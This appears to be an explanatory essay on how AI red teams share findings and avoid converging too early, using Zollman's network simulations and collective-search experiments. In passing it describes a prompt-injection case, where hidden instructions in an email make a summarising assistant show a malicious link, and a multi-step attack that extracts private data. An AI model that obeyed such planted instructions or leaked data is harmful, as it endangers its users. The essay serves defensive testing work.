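# How red teams should share findings without converging too early on known attack types

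## What red teams search for and how sharing could narrow the search

An AI red team is a group of people or programs that attacks an AI system, with the permission of whoever runs it, to find its failures before others do. These failures range from security breaches, such as an assistant passing its user's private data to a stranger, to harmful answers, such as usable instructions for a crime. Several red teams often work on the same system, and somebody has to decide how much of each team's findings the others may see. Sharing a successful attack saves work, but it also gives every team a reason to try the same thing again.

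*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name "red team" to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for its own forces and red for the enemy. American military simulations kept the colours during the Cold War, and the National Security Agency began using red teams to test classified computer systems in the 1980s. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Department of Defense set up formal red-team units, partly to counter groupthink among analysts, so red teams were used to keep experts from agreeing too soon long before they tested chatbots.

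### Who searches, and what they bring back

Some red teams work for the developer. Microsoft has had an internal AI red team since 2018, and by October 2024 it had run more than 80 operations on over 100 products, as Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues report in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025). Other teams are external, such as the 41 researchers and professionals, in fields from chemistry to law, whom OpenAI recruited for GPT-4, according to *What is Red Teaming?* by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers. Developers also hire specialist firms, whose staff may see the job differently. In interviews for *Organization Matters* (2025), people at such firms described red teaming as simulated attack aimed at technical risks, while employees of technology companies described something closer to interpreting how a system responds and how that response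 would affect a person.

Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute also organise exercises, as do companies that invite the public to take part. *Reality Check* (2025) describes the public's role as complementing expert testers and widening the range of risks tested. In December 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, listed 19 public competitions and 8.5 million red-teaming conversations. Microsoft took a more selective approach in July 2026 with an alliance of universities, researchers and regional experts, which Siva Kumar (2026) describes in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*.

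Finally, people use or train language models, called attacker models, to write attacks on another model. The Frontier Model Forum describes an early Google DeepMind experiment in which attacker models produced about 500,000 questions that drew offensive replies from a chatbot. Much of the research now takes this approach. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods, of which 190 were automated and 38 were manual.

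Bullwinkel and colleagues divide a finding into the system under test, the actor whom the team imitates (a criminal, or an ordinary user who stumbles on the failure), the techniques and exact steps, the weakness that made the attack possible, and the impact. In one of their examples, a scammer hides instructions in a message to someone who uses an assistant to summarise email. The assistant cannot reliably distinguish the instructions it should follow from the text it is summarising, so it shows the user a malicious link. The weakness is this confusion between instructions and text, which many other messages could also exploit.

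OpenAI's testers commonly record the prompt, the answer, the category, the level of risk and their reasons for choosing that level, according to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024). A hundred such records can all describe the same weakness, so counting them is a poor way to judge a search.

### Coverage and attack success rate

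An attack type is a family of attacks that work the same way, not a single prompt. Suppose three teams test a system and each finds four attack types. Together they may have found twelve types, or only four if they all found the same ones, and each team's own report would look the same either way.

Coverage is the share of a system's distinct failure types that the testing as a whole has reached. If the system in the example has twenty failure types, and each attack type exposes one of them, coverage is 60 percent when the teams work apart and 20 percent when they work from the first team's results. (In practice nobody knows the total, though software inspectors have ways to estimate such a number from the overlap between teams.) Attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that work. If each team makes 100 attempts, it might succeed 25 times when the teams explore different parts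 of the system separately, and 60 times when they start from the first team's results, because they already know what to do. Sharing would then raise the success rate from 25 to 60 percent while reducing coverage by two thirds.

Those figures are invented, but the two measures also diverge in experiments. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained an attacker model three times, rewarding only success. By the end, the variety among its attacks on any one target behaviour had fallen to about 62% of its starting level, while the share of first attempts that succeeded had risen by between 58 and 81 percentage points. Tava measured variety as the distance between texts rather than the number of failure types, so the result suggests a risk to coverage but does not measure it.

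*Large Empirical Case Study* (2026), which adapts an exploration algorithm to red teaming, is a smaller case that does count attack types. One optimised search of 180 seconds found five real attacks, all of the same type, while three simpler 60-second searches found three attacks of two types. The approach that finds the most attacks can therefore differ from the one that finds the most types. These results don't establish that splitting up a search is better, because the numbers are small and the two approaches used different search programs.

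Another weakness of attack success rates is that two rates often measure different things. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the rate depends on which harmful requests the testers chose, who or what judged success, and how many tries counted as one attempt. For example, an attack that works one time in ten will work at least once in eight independent tries about 57 percent of the time. The same attack on the same system can therefore have a success rate of 10 percent or 57 percent, depending only on whether an attempt is one try or eight.

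To measure coverage, someone must first define the types of attack. *AutoRedClaw* (2026), an automated red-teaming system for AI agents, reports coverage separately from the number of successes. It pairs nine risk categories with twelve attack strategies and counts how many of the 108 possible pairs its successful attacks have reached. Within the first 500 successes, it had reached more than 95 pairs for attacks that start from the agent's internal state and more than 65 for attacks that come from its surroundings. These counts are far more informative than the number of successes alone. But a failure that fits none of the nine categories cannot raise the score, however serious it is. Feffer and colleagues point out more generally that the instructions for an exercise limit the harms it can reveal, so coverage depends partly on what someone decided before testing began.

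Low coverage is also easy to miss, because an attack type that nobody tried does not appear in the results. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, wrote in 2025 that red teaming can prove that a weakness exists but not that none does.

### What teams can share, and with whom

"Sharing findings" can mean sharing at least four things, and the use of each depends on who receives it. The table applies them to the email assistant.

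| What someone shares | In the email example | Use to the people who repair | Effect on other searchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about the system | The assistant reads incoming mail and can show links | Little, since they built it | Saves each team from working this out; favours no single attack type |
| The flaw | The model confuses instructions with text it is reading | Identifies what has to change | Prevents rediscovery; invites variations on the same weakness |
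| The working attack | The message that produced the link | Lets them reproduce the failure and test the repair | Brings quick success to anyone who copies it; can become one step in a longer attack |
| The judgement of which directions look promising | Incoming mail is the place to look | Helps them decide what to measure first | Moves effort before anyone has tried the alternatives |

Red teams have hardly any reason to withhold findings from defenders, and sharing them early lets repairs start before the campaign ends. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a division of labour in which the red team identifies risks and product teams develop the repairs, and a product team can do little to fix a weakness it doesn't know about. When Microsoft tested Bing Chat, its first product built on GPT-4, more than 50 specialists worked in weekly rounds and passed their findings to the people responsible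 for measurement and repair.

There is also a good case for sharing between teams. In the example of three teams that each found the same four attack types, eight of the twelve discoveries were repeats, and the teams could have spent those hours on other searches. Teams can also build on each other's findings. In one Microsoft operation, testers learned which internal functions an application had, used that knowledge to make the application write a script, and then ran the script to extract private data. If one team had found the functions and not shared them, a second team skilled at the later steps would have had nothing to apply that skill to.

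Sharing an attack sometimes frees people to search for something else. Anthropic taught biosecurity experts how to get past its models' safeguards before they spent more than 150 hours testing what the models knew about biology. Making the experts rediscover known attacks would have taken time away from work that needed their scarce expertise in biology.

Still, a known success draws testers toward similar attacks. In the Bing Chat case, the second round of testing started from a list of risks that an earlier, open-ended round had found in the underlying model. The Frontier Model Forum's account says this made the second round more targeted, and that the team still found a series of new risks. A shared list therefore does not have to stop a team from finding new risks. But we can't tell how much the list narrowed this search, because no other team tested the product without it, and a new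 product would have had some new risks anyway.

Keeping teams apart does not guarantee variety either. Microsoft has released its attack software, PyRIT, for anyone to use, and two teams that run the same built-in strategies may well find the same things without communicating, which is usually called correlated search. Ahmad and colleagues discuss a separate reason to restrict access to working attacks, which is that an attack leaked outside the red team can help people who mean harm. This concern would remain even if sharing never narrowed anyone's search.

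### Why a sensible team follows the others

Anyone who repeatedly chooses among options of unknown value faces a tradeoff between exploration, trying options to learn their value, and exploitation, using the option that has done best so far. The standard example is a gambler choosing among several slot machines. A red team faces the same tradeoff when it decides how many hours to spend on each attack type.

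Suppose a team hears that a certain attack type works 40 percent of the time. The team also has a new idea, which it thinks has a 20 percent chance of working 60 percent of the time and an 80 percent chance of working 5 percent of the time. The new idea's expected success rate is 0.2 × 0.60 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 16 percent. A team that wants successes will drop the idea and use the known attack. This choice is reasonable, and every other team that hears about the known attack's success rate will reason the same way.

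If the same choice is scored by coverage, the known attack type adds nothing, because it is already on the list. Even if the new idea works only one time in twenty, it has a 92 percent chance of succeeding at least once in fifty independent attempts, and one success is enough to add a new type to the list. Some ideas never work, and then the fifty attempts show only that the idea seems not to work. Even so, the new idea is the better choice by coverage, though it was the worse one by the previous score. News of a success is therefore harmful mainly when teams get credit for any success, whether or not it adds a new type.

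Premature convergence occurs when a group settles on one option before giving the others a fair trial. The remedy in the research literature is transient diversity, meaning that members try different things for long enough for the group to test the options. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* (Smaldino, Moser and colleagues, 2024) argues that many seemingly unrelated mechanisms work by prolonging these differences, including sparse networks, infrequent contact and reluctance to copy. These mechanisms also slow the group down. The best-known example is the Zollman effect, the finding that in some simulations groups with fewer communication links reach the truth more often but more slowly.

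Attacker models face a similar conflict between exploiting known attacks and exploring new ones. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) noted that automated methods often either repeated known strategies or produced novel attacks that did not work.

### Collecting failures is not the same as reaching agreement

The advice about transient diversity doesn't carry straight over to red teams, because the models behind it describe a group with a different aim. Smaldino and colleagues write that in all these models, the problem is well specified and too hard for one person, everyone agrees on how good a given solution is and prefers the best one they know, and the members cooperate. The diversity has to be transient because the group is supposed to end up with one common solution. For example, doctors who have learned which of two treatments works should stop prescribing the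 other.

A red team has no such end point, because it aims to find all the serious failures, and the second worst can still do harm after the worst is found. Scientists who converge too early may come to believe something false, whereas a red team that does so can be entirely right about the attack type it has settled on but fail to look for others. Differences between searchers are therefore worth keeping throughout the search.

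Some repetition is still useful. Language models give varying answers to the same prompt, so testers need many attempts to learn how likely a failure is, and more after a repair to learn whether it holds. Some types of failure also deserve more attention than others. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that basic techniques often work as well as sophisticated ones, and they advise teams to put simple attacks first because real adversaries are more likely to use them. A team that tried only exotic attacks would cover a wide range of attacks that may never happen. Some decisions do require agreement, such as which flaw to repair first and whether the system is fit for release, but these come after the search and don't require testers to have searched in the same place.

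Fixing weaknesses also changes the options teams choose between. In the simplest models, each slot machine has fixed odds, but a developer who fixes a weakness removes the payoff from the attacks that used it. Microsoft did this with its Phi-3 models, in repeated rounds of attack and repair that Bullwinkel and colleagues call break-fix cycles. If the other teams receive the repaired version, the attack that attracted them stops working and they have to look for others. If they keep testing the old version, they will still be tempted to use that attack because it still works.

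## Zollman's simulated research communities and when their result holds

The Zollman effect is named after Kevin Zollman, a philosopher who simulated groups of scientists choosing between two treatments. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), he used a 1998 model by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal to study how widely researchers should share their results. The effect is the main theoretical reason to worry about red teams sharing everything, but it holds only under fairly narrow conditions.

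### The model and one worked update

Zollman's model is a bandit problem in which scientists choose between two treatments, called arms. They know that the old treatment, A, succeeds with probability 0.5. The new treatment, B, succeeds with probability 0.501, but the scientists know only that its rate is either 0.501 or 0.499.

Each scientist, or agent, starts with a random degree of belief, between 0 and 1, that B is the better treatment. In every round, each agent whose belief is above 0.5 gives B to 1,000 patients, and each of the others gives A to 1,000 patients. Every agent then uses Bayes' rule to update its belief on its own results and those of its neighbours, the agents it has a communication link with.

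Bayes' rule is easiest to follow in odds, which are the belief divided by one minus the belief. Each success of B multiplies the odds that B is better by 0.501/0.499, and each failure divides them by the same number. If B succeeds 480 times in 1,000, there are 40 more failures than successes, so the odds are multiplied by (0.501/0.499)^(−40), or about 0.85. An agent with a belief of 0.52 has odds of 0.52/0.48, or 1.083. The batch lowers these to 0.923, which is a belief of 0.48, so the agent gives A in the next round. The same batch would switch any agent with a belief between 0.50 and 0.54 to A.

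No agent in this example has made a mistake. B succeeds 480 times or fewer in about one batch out of ten, and about 46 percent of its batches contain fewer than 500 successes, which counts as evidence against B even though it is the better treatment. Good batches outweigh bad ones in the long run, but only if some agent keeps giving B. Results from A provide no evidence about B, because A succeeds half the time whether B is better or worse. Once every agent's belief has fallen below 0.5, the group gets no more evidence about B and stays with A permanently.

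Agents who make the opposite mistake and wrongly prefer B keep testing it, and the results eventually change their minds. Zollman reports that groups always end up right when A is the better treatment, so the only lasting error in this model is giving up too early on the new treatment, B, when it is better.

Zollman also gives a small example. Four researchers have beliefs of 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66 that a new treatment is better. The two who favour it try it, and both get mildly discouraging results. Each result had a 40 percent chance of occurring if the treatment is better and a 60 percent chance if it is worse. When all four hear both results, their beliefs fall to 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46, and nobody tries the treatment again. If the treatment is better, the chance of this happening is 16 percent. If the most confident researcher had not heard the colleague's result, that researcher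 would have had a belief of about 0.56 and tested the treatment again.

### Who sees the bad batch

In a complete network, every agent sees the batch of 480 successes, but in a cycle only the agent who produced it and that agent's two neighbours do. In a group of ten, the other seven carry on as before, and those who favour B may soon have better results to share.

Zollman compared these two networks with a wheel, which is a cycle plus one agent at the centre who exchanges results with everyone. He ran the simulation 10,000 times at each group size. The cycle found the better treatment most often, followed by the wheel and then the complete network. Groups of ten agents found it in about 97 percent of runs in a cycle and about 89 percent in a complete network. The complete network was the fastest, followed by the wheel and then the cycle.

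Bala and Goyal proved that, under mild assumptions, an infinite line of agents who each see only their immediate neighbors is certain to learn the truth. The certainty disappears if a few agents, whom they called a royal family, are visible to everyone. Zollman used the wheel, in which one agent is linked to all the others, to test whether this happens because prominent individuals mislead everybody at once. The complete network has no prominent individuals but did worse than the wheel, which suggests that the number of links matters more than who has them.

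Zollman then tested every possible network of three to six agents. Among the networks of six, the share of possible links present predicted success better than any other common measure, and more links meant less success. How unequally the links were distributed made no difference. Four of the five most reliable networks had so few links that removing any one would have split the group in two. All five were still connected, however, and a group needs some links for good results to reach everyone.

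The sparse networks did better because their agents changed behaviour more slowly. When treatment B gave disappointing results, about four times as many agents switched treatments in the complete six-agent network as in the most reliable one. When only one agent was still using B, the complete network was almost three times as likely to have nobody using it in the next round.

Something similar may have happened in medicine. Wu and O'Connor (2021), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, describe Zollman's historical example, the early twentieth-century debate over whether acid or bacteria caused stomach ulcers. A 1954 study by Palmer convinced the field that bacteria could not live in the stomach, and this view lasted until Warren and Marshall's work in the early 1980s. If fewer people had read Palmer's study, somebody might have kept looking for bacteria. A single case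 can't show how often this happens, and we remember this one because the abandoned theory turned out to be right.

### How easily the effect disappears

Zollman wrote that the ranking of the three networks stays the same however much better B is. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, tested this by running the model at least 10,000 times at each of many settings. With ten agents and 1,000 trials a round, the cycle's advantage over the complete network fell below 2 percentage points when B's success rate was 0.51. They found no advantage when the rate was 0.525 or higher.

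The cycle never did worse, so Zollman may be right that it is always at least slightly better. But if the difference is too small to show up in 10,000 runs, it doesn't justify withholding findings from anyone.

The model's arithmetic explains why the effect disappears so quickly. The second and third columns of this table follow from the success rates, and the last column gives the simulation results for ten agents.

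| B's success rate | Batches of 1,000 with fewer than 500 successes | Average number of trials of B to raise a belief from 0.5 to 0.9999 | Cycle's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.501 | 46% | about 1,150,000 | about 8 points |
| 0.51 | 25% | about 11,500 | under 2 points |
| 0.525 | 5% | about 1,800 | none found |

Zollman stopped a run and counted it as correct when every agent's belief in B passed 0.9999. If B's success rate is 0.501, ten agents who all give B need more than a hundred rounds to collect enough evidence, which leaves many chances for bad luck to mislead them. If the rate is 0.525, they can collect enough in a single round.

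Rosenstock and colleagues held B at 0.51, varied the number of trials per round from 10 to 10,000, and found that the cycle's advantage grew as the number fell. Agents who run few trials per round revise their beliefs after only a few patients, so a short unlucky streak can make them stop testing B before they have enough results to estimate its average well.

The effect was weaker in larger groups. With B back at 0.501, a complete network of 100 agents was right in 99.12% of runs and a cycle of 100 was right in all of them. The cycle took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the complete network. At 1,000 patients per agent per round, the cycle treated nearly 200 million patients and the complete network about 2 million, for a gain in accuracy of less than one percentage point.

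The effect therefore needs few agents, small samples and options that are hard to tell apart. Rosenstock and colleagues point out that the resulting advice is odd, because it would let people see less data in the conditions where good data are scarcest. They also doubt that anyone can tell which real communities meet these conditions, because the model leaves so much out. They got similar results from a more elaborate version that Zollman published in 2010, in which agents consider every possible success rate for B instead of just two.

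The need for transient diversity did hold up in all the models they discuss, and cutting links is only one way to get it. Zollman takes much the same position in a more recent survey of the field, *Beliefs and Social Networks* (2025), writing that there is no single answer to whether more connections are good or bad, and that diversity is valuable when the problem is difficult but matters little when it is easy. The survey adds that results from experiments with people searching for solutions in networks are broadly consistent with this view.

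### Agents who keep exploring

The agents in the 2007 model never try the treatment they think is worse, but those in Kummerfeld and Zollman's *Conservatism and the Scientific State of Nature* (2016) sometimes do. Each of the eight agents usually takes the option with the higher average payoff so far, based on its own and its neighbours' results, but takes the other with a fixed probability, ε (epsilon). The worse option always yields 0. The better one yields 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 9, so its payoff is often negative.

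Agents in the cycle earned more than agents in the complete network when ε was low, as expected from the earlier model, but less when ε was high.

To see why, suppose that all eight agents have come to prefer the worse option. If ε is 0.05, the chance that at least one of them tries the better option in the next round is 34 percent. If ε is 0.35, the chance is 97 percent. A group that explores this often won't neglect an option for long, so sharing unfavorable results does little harm. Sharing favorable results is still just as useful, because all eight agents in the complete network learn from each exploratory trial, compared with only three in the cycle.

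This result also depends on how hard the problem is. Rosenstock and colleagues reran the model with each agent making 50 pulls a round. The cycle's advantage at low ε and the complete network's advantage at high ε both shrank when the better option was easier to recognise. With a standard deviation of 9, a batch of 50 pulls averages less than zero about 22 percent of the time if the average payoff is 1, but less than once in a thousand batches if the average payoff is 4.

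It is harder to see why anyone would explore this much voluntarily. *Strategic Experimentation* (Bolton and Harris, 1999) analyses a group in which each agent can learn from the others' experiments. Information is then a public good, so each agent is tempted to leave the experimenting to others. The paper also identifies an opposing incentive. An agent that expects others to experiment later has a reason to experiment more now, because doing so makes their results available sooner.

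*Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) puts language-model agents into a simple game of this kind. A safe arm returns 10. An unknown arm returns a fixed amount, the same for everyone, minus 8 for each pull. If that amount is 24, each pull nets 16, so the group gains by finding out. If it is 4, the first agent to pull the arm loses 4 instead of gaining 10. An agent can avoid this risk by waiting to see what another agent gets, but if they all wait, none of them learns the amount.

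Kummerfeld and Zollman conclude that leaving scientists to themselves can be inefficient, and that encouraging unpopular, risky work would sometimes improve results. *Bandit Social Learning With Exploration Episodes* (2026) similarly finds that a group needs exploration driven from outside even when some happens on its own. This also holds if agents care only about the best result in a series of choices, not the total. A red-teamer who hopes for one spectacular attack has roughly these preferences, so a bounty for the best attack may not produce enough exploration.

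### Alternatives to silence and their costs

Rosenstock and colleagues argue that withholding results is a poor way to keep a group from settling too early. Agents who are stubborn or like to explore will keep testing an option that looks unpromising. A community can also demand more data before it accepts or rejects a theory, as some social sciences have started to do after many findings failed to replicate. Both approaches keep alternatives under consideration while still letting everyone use all the evidence.

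Wu and O'Connor compare a wider range of mechanisms, including some that nobody would adopt on purpose.

| What keeps the options open | How it does so | Costs |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer communication links | Bad luck misleads fewer people | Good results spread slowly too; subgroups can end up in permanent disagreement |
| Stubbornness or mild confirmation bias | People keep testing what they already favour | In larger amounts it splits the group into camps; it is hard to adjust |
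| A few members who read everyone's results but keep their own private | The others have less data and so explore for longer | The benefit goes to those who withhold |
| A dominant group that ignores some colleagues | It tests poor options for longer, and the people it ignores learn from this | It is unjust, and the dominant group learns less |
| Funding for unpopular work, or lotteries among proposals | Somebody always tests the less promising options | Explorers risk getting less credit and may need compensation |

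They prefer the last of these, along with giving more weight to researchers whom the field has overlooked. They suspect that limiting communication will often do more harm than good, partly because its benefits depend on how difficult the problem is, which people usually don't know in advance. Combining remedies can also backfire. When Zollman's agents were stubborn and also had few links, they learned so slowly that the group behaved much like one that never reaches agreement.

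Wu and O'Connor do make an exception for temporary isolation. Four teams in the Event Horizon Telescope project each made an image of a black hole separately, using different methods, and compared their images only at the end. The images were very similar. If the teams had been in contact, the similarity might have meant only that they had influenced each other.

This is an example of staged sharing, in which people search separately first and pool their results at a set time. Wu and O'Connor point out that the benefit differs somewhat from the one in Zollman's model, because all four teams investigated the same thing but used different methods. Similarly, if three red teams each use a different method and all fail to break a safeguard, that is better evidence that the safeguard works than three failures with the same method.

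### Attack types as arms

In a red-team version of the model, each arm is an attack type and each pull is an attempt. The known attack, whose success rate everyone has seen, is treatment A, and an untested attack is treatment B. Using the known attack again teaches the team little about the untested one. A team that wants successes will choose whichever attack it believes works more often, as Zollman's agents do.

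Red teams often meet two of the three conditions for the Zollman effect, because a system may have only a handful of teams testing it and each may try a new idea only a few dozen times. It is less clear whether they meet the third, which is that the options are hard to tell apart. An attack type that works 40 percent of the time is easy to distinguish from one that works 5 percent of the time, so finding the best attack may not be hard. But coverage depends on distinguishing an attack that works 5 percent of the time from one that never works, which is hard.

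Zollman's model mainly shows the risk of sharing negative results. The simulated groups go wrong when an unlucky batch of results convinces everyone to give up on B. For red teams, the equivalent is a report that a new attack type does not work. Reports of success can also narrow a search by attracting imitators, but that is a different mechanism, which Zollman's results don't measure.

Suppose three teams could each try an attack type that works one time in twenty. The first team makes 20 attempts, and there is a 36 percent chance that all of them fail. If the team then announces that the type doesn't work and the others believe it, nobody discovers that it works. If all three teams make 20 attempts without talking to each other, the chance that all 60 fail is only 5 percent. The teams are more likely to find the attack when they don't communicate, as we would expect from Zollman's model.

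A higher standard of evidence works just as well. The teams can share every result if they agree not to give up on an attack type until they have made 60 attempts between them. The chance of missing an attack type that works is again 5 percent. Because everyone can stop at the first success, the teams need about 19 attempts on average, compared with about 38 when each team works alone and stops at its own first success.

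This calculation assumes that the attack works equally often for every team. But one team may fail 60 times because it lacks a skill that another has, so the rule should require attempts by more than one team. A report of failure should also include how the team made its attempts and how many it made, so that readers can tell five failed attempts from five thousand.

Reports without the underlying results can do more damage than anything in Zollman's model, where agents see each other's data. Zollman's survey also describes a model called the information cascade, in which people see only each other's conclusions. Each person in turn privately draws three marbles from a bag and announces whether they think it contains more red or more blue. Suppose you are fourth in line, have drawn two blue and one red, and have heard three people say red. The first must have drawn at least two red marbles,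 so that draw and yours together give blue at best a tie. You say red, and so does everyone after you. But the third person would have said red whatever they drew, so the three announcements may provide little more evidence than one.

Red teams could easily do the same with an attack type. If the second team skips it because the first did, and the third because the first two did, the organiser sees three teams agreeing that it is not worth trying, though perhaps only one tested it.

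When the searchers are attacker models, adding more of them may not add much independent search. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) gave language models difficult arithmetic problems in teams of 3, 10 and 30, and varied how many teammates each could see. It measures a team's effective size as N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ), where N is the number of agents and ρ is how strongly pairs of them agree. If ρ were 0.3, ten agents would count as 2.7 and thirty as only 3.1. In the experiment, when nearly all the agents could see each other, effective size almost stopped growing as teams got larger. Agreement is good when a problem has one right answer, so this doesn't show that linked teams do worse at arithmetic. But when the goal is coverage, a team of thirty with an effective size of three gains little from most of its members.

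The organiser of a red-teaming exercise can often tell teams what to investigate, whereas Wu and O'Connor note that no central body can simply do this with scientists. The organiser can assign some teams to unpopular attack types and pay them for their time whether or not they succeed, which would deal with the public-good problem directly. Everyone could then share their results, as in Kummerfeld and Zollman's complete network of explorers, and exploration would not depend on anyone's willingness to do it.

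### Where the comparison fails

The most important difference is that red teams are collecting working attack types, not trying to agree on the best one. The figures of 89 and 97 percent measure how often a group settles on the better arm, not how many working arms it would find if there were twenty.

For the same reason, the tests by Rosenstock and colleagues are less reassuring for red teams than for scientists. They found that links do no harm when one option is clearly better, because everyone soon recognises it. But when a red team rewards any success, a clearly better attack is the greatest threat to variety, because everyone will soon use it and ignore the weaker ones. Cutting links would only delay this. Zollman's cycles also settle on one option eventually, so a red team that wants lasting variety has to change what it rewards or assign the work.

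Repairs also make old evidence unreliable. In the model, a belief of 0.9999 is safe to act on because B's success rate never changes. After a patch, even an attack that failed on the old version may work on the new one. Teams therefore need to know which version each result came from, and they have a reason to retry attack types they had abandoned.

Language models may be poorly suited to this. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026) cites a comparison in which models that reason before answering explored bandit problems much as people do when the odds stayed fixed, but fell short when the odds changed.

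Real attack types also depend on each other, and nobody has a complete list of them. Wu and O'Connor acknowledge both as limits of bandit models in general. If two attack types exploit the same weakness, testing one provides information about the other, and the teams need less diversity than the model suggests. But they may need more if some attacks work only in combination. Wu and O'Connor give the example of a drug that loses to its rival in every trial, so doctors stop prescribing it, although it would have been very beneficial together with a third treatment. Similarly, an attack type that fails every time on its own could be the missing step in a longer attack, and testing it alone would not reveal this.

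## Experiments on groups that copy each other's solutions

Sharing can also narrow a search when people drop their own half-finished ideas to copy someone else's success. Zollman's simulations leave this out, so researchers study it with a different kind of model, whose predictions they have tested on people and, more recently, on language models.

### Search on a landscape

In his survey, Zollman calls this kind of model a landscape search problem. A landscape has hundreds or thousands of options, whereas a bandit problem has only a few. Similar options are next to each other, and anyone who tries one learns its payoff. On a smooth landscape, the payoffs rise toward a single peak, and a searcher who keeps stepping upward will reach it. A rugged landscape has many peaks of different heights, and the same searcher may stop on a low one, called a local peak, because every step from there leads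 down.

Suppose a solution consists of three digits, each 0 or 1. It scores 60 if it contains no 1s, 40 if it contains one, 55 if it contains two and 100 if it contains three. Searchers change one digit at a time and keep any change that raises the score. One searcher has 000, which scores 60, and is stuck because changing any digit lowers the score to 40. Another has 011, which scores only 55 but is one change away from 111. Left alone, the second searcher will soon reach 100. If the second searcher instead copies 000, a sensible choice since 60 is more than 55, both are stuck at 60.

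Most simulations use a larger version called the NK landscape, where N is the number of digits and K measures how much the value of each digit depends on the others. If K is 0, a searcher can set each digit separately and will reach the highest peak. As K approaches half of N, searchers who change one digit at a time get stuck on local peaks.

Lazer and Friedman's *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation* (2007) used such landscapes to compare groups in which everyone sees everyone's solution with groups in which each agent sees only its nearest neighbours' solutions. The agents copied the best solution they could see. The fully connected groups did best on easy problems. Shore, Bernstein and Lazer (2015) recount in *Facts and Figuring* that well-connected groups led at first on hard problems but later fell behind.

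When everyone is connected, the best early solution reaches the whole group almost at once, and everyone then searches from the same place. In the slower network, that solution takes many rounds to spread, and agents it hasn't reached yet keep improving their own. Some of these end up better than the early solution and then spread through the network too.

For a red team, which wants every high peak and not just the highest, copying is a greater risk than these simulations suggest.

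### Two experiments with opposite results

*Propagation of innovations in networked groups* (Mason, Jones and Goldstone, 2008) tested the prediction on people. It compared fully connected groups with small-world groups, in which most links are local and a few reach across the group. Smaldino and colleagues report that the fully connected groups did better when the problem had one solution, and the small-world groups did better when it had several local peaks. Lazer and Friedman's simulation would lead us to expect both results.

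Four years later, Mason and Watts found the opposite in *Collaborative learning in networks* (2012), a series of 256 web-based experiments. Groups of 16 people searched a two-dimensional map for 15 rounds. In each round, everyone picked a point, learned its payoff, and saw the points and payoffs of three neighbours. The eight networks differed in the average number of steps between two people. Groups with fewer steps between people earned more, even on complex landscapes.

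*Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* reanalyzes 232 of these games. The average payoff fell by 4.65 points for each extra step between people, or about 8 points between the fastest network and the slowest. Despite the large number of games, the trend is uncertain because there were only eight networks. When the reanalysis averages the games within each network, the trend falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

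Some later reviews misreport this experiment. Zollman's survey lists it among those in which limiting information helped. Smaldino and colleagues write that fully connected groups did best, but the experiment had no fully connected groups. Everyone had three neighbours in all eight networks, so Mason and Watts varied how the links were arranged but not how many there were. Their result is a good reason to doubt that slow networks are always better on hard problems, but they didn't test what happens when a group moves from seeing three people's results to seeing everyone's.

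### Copying the best or copying the majority

The two sides may disagree because their searchers copied in different ways. In *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, Barkoczi and Galesic (2016) gave 100 simulated agents problems whose solutions were strings of 15 digits. Each agent looked at the solutions of three of its contacts and considered either the one with the highest payoff or the most common one, depending on which rule it was given. It switched only if that solution had a higher payoff than its own, and otherwise tried changing one digit of its own solution.

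On hard problems, agents that copied the best solution did better in networks that spread solutions slowly, as in Lazer and Friedman's simulation, while agents that copied the majority did better in fast networks, as people did in Mason and Watts's experiment. Barkoczi and Galesic can't be sure which rule those people followed, but they seem to have been disproportionately likely to copy a solution that two or three of their neighbours shared, much like copying the majority.

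The majority rule delays copying. If an agent's three contacts all have different solutions, none is the most common, and the agent keeps searching alone. A good solution spreads only after several agents have adopted it, so a fast network does less harm. In all ten networks that Barkoczi and Galesic tested, agents that copied the majority found better solutions than agents that copied the best solution they saw. In fully connected groups, majority copying left several solutions in use at the end, while copying the best left only one.

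A shared list that ranks attacks by success rate encourages red teams to copy the best ones. The majority rule would preserve more variety, but it would be odd to ask teams to follow it, because they would ignore a real weakness until someone else had found it too. The organiser can delay copying in much the same way by withholding results for a while.

### When to share

Some solutions need parts that different people developed separately. Smaldino and colleagues describe an experiment by Derex and Boyd (2016) in which players combined ingredients into a potion against a virus. A recipe that worked became an ingredient for later potions, so early discoveries determined what a group could make next. To get furthest, a group had to develop separate lines of recipes and then combine them. No fully connected group did this, but more than half of the partially connected groups did.

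Attacks with several steps, like the Microsoft operation that ended in the extraction of private data, can have the same structure. If every team works on the first promising step reported, nobody may develop the other steps. Complete isolation would also fail, because nobody could combine the steps.

Groups may avoid converging too early if their members are in contact only intermittently. Bernstein, Shore and Lazer (2018), in *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence*, compared constant, intermittent and no contact. According to *Collaborative Spatial Learning*, their finding shows that intermittent contact can do better than constant contact because it restores independent exploration. A group can also start with few links and add more. Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney (2026), in *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups*, cite work by Almaatouq and colleagues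 (2020) in which networks that gradually grew denser could beat any fixed network. People explored independently first and then pooled what they had found.

These results fit staged sharing well, but they don't show how long each stage should last. If Lazer and Friedman are right that well-connected groups lead early, immediate sharing may help a two-day exercise but not a two-month one.

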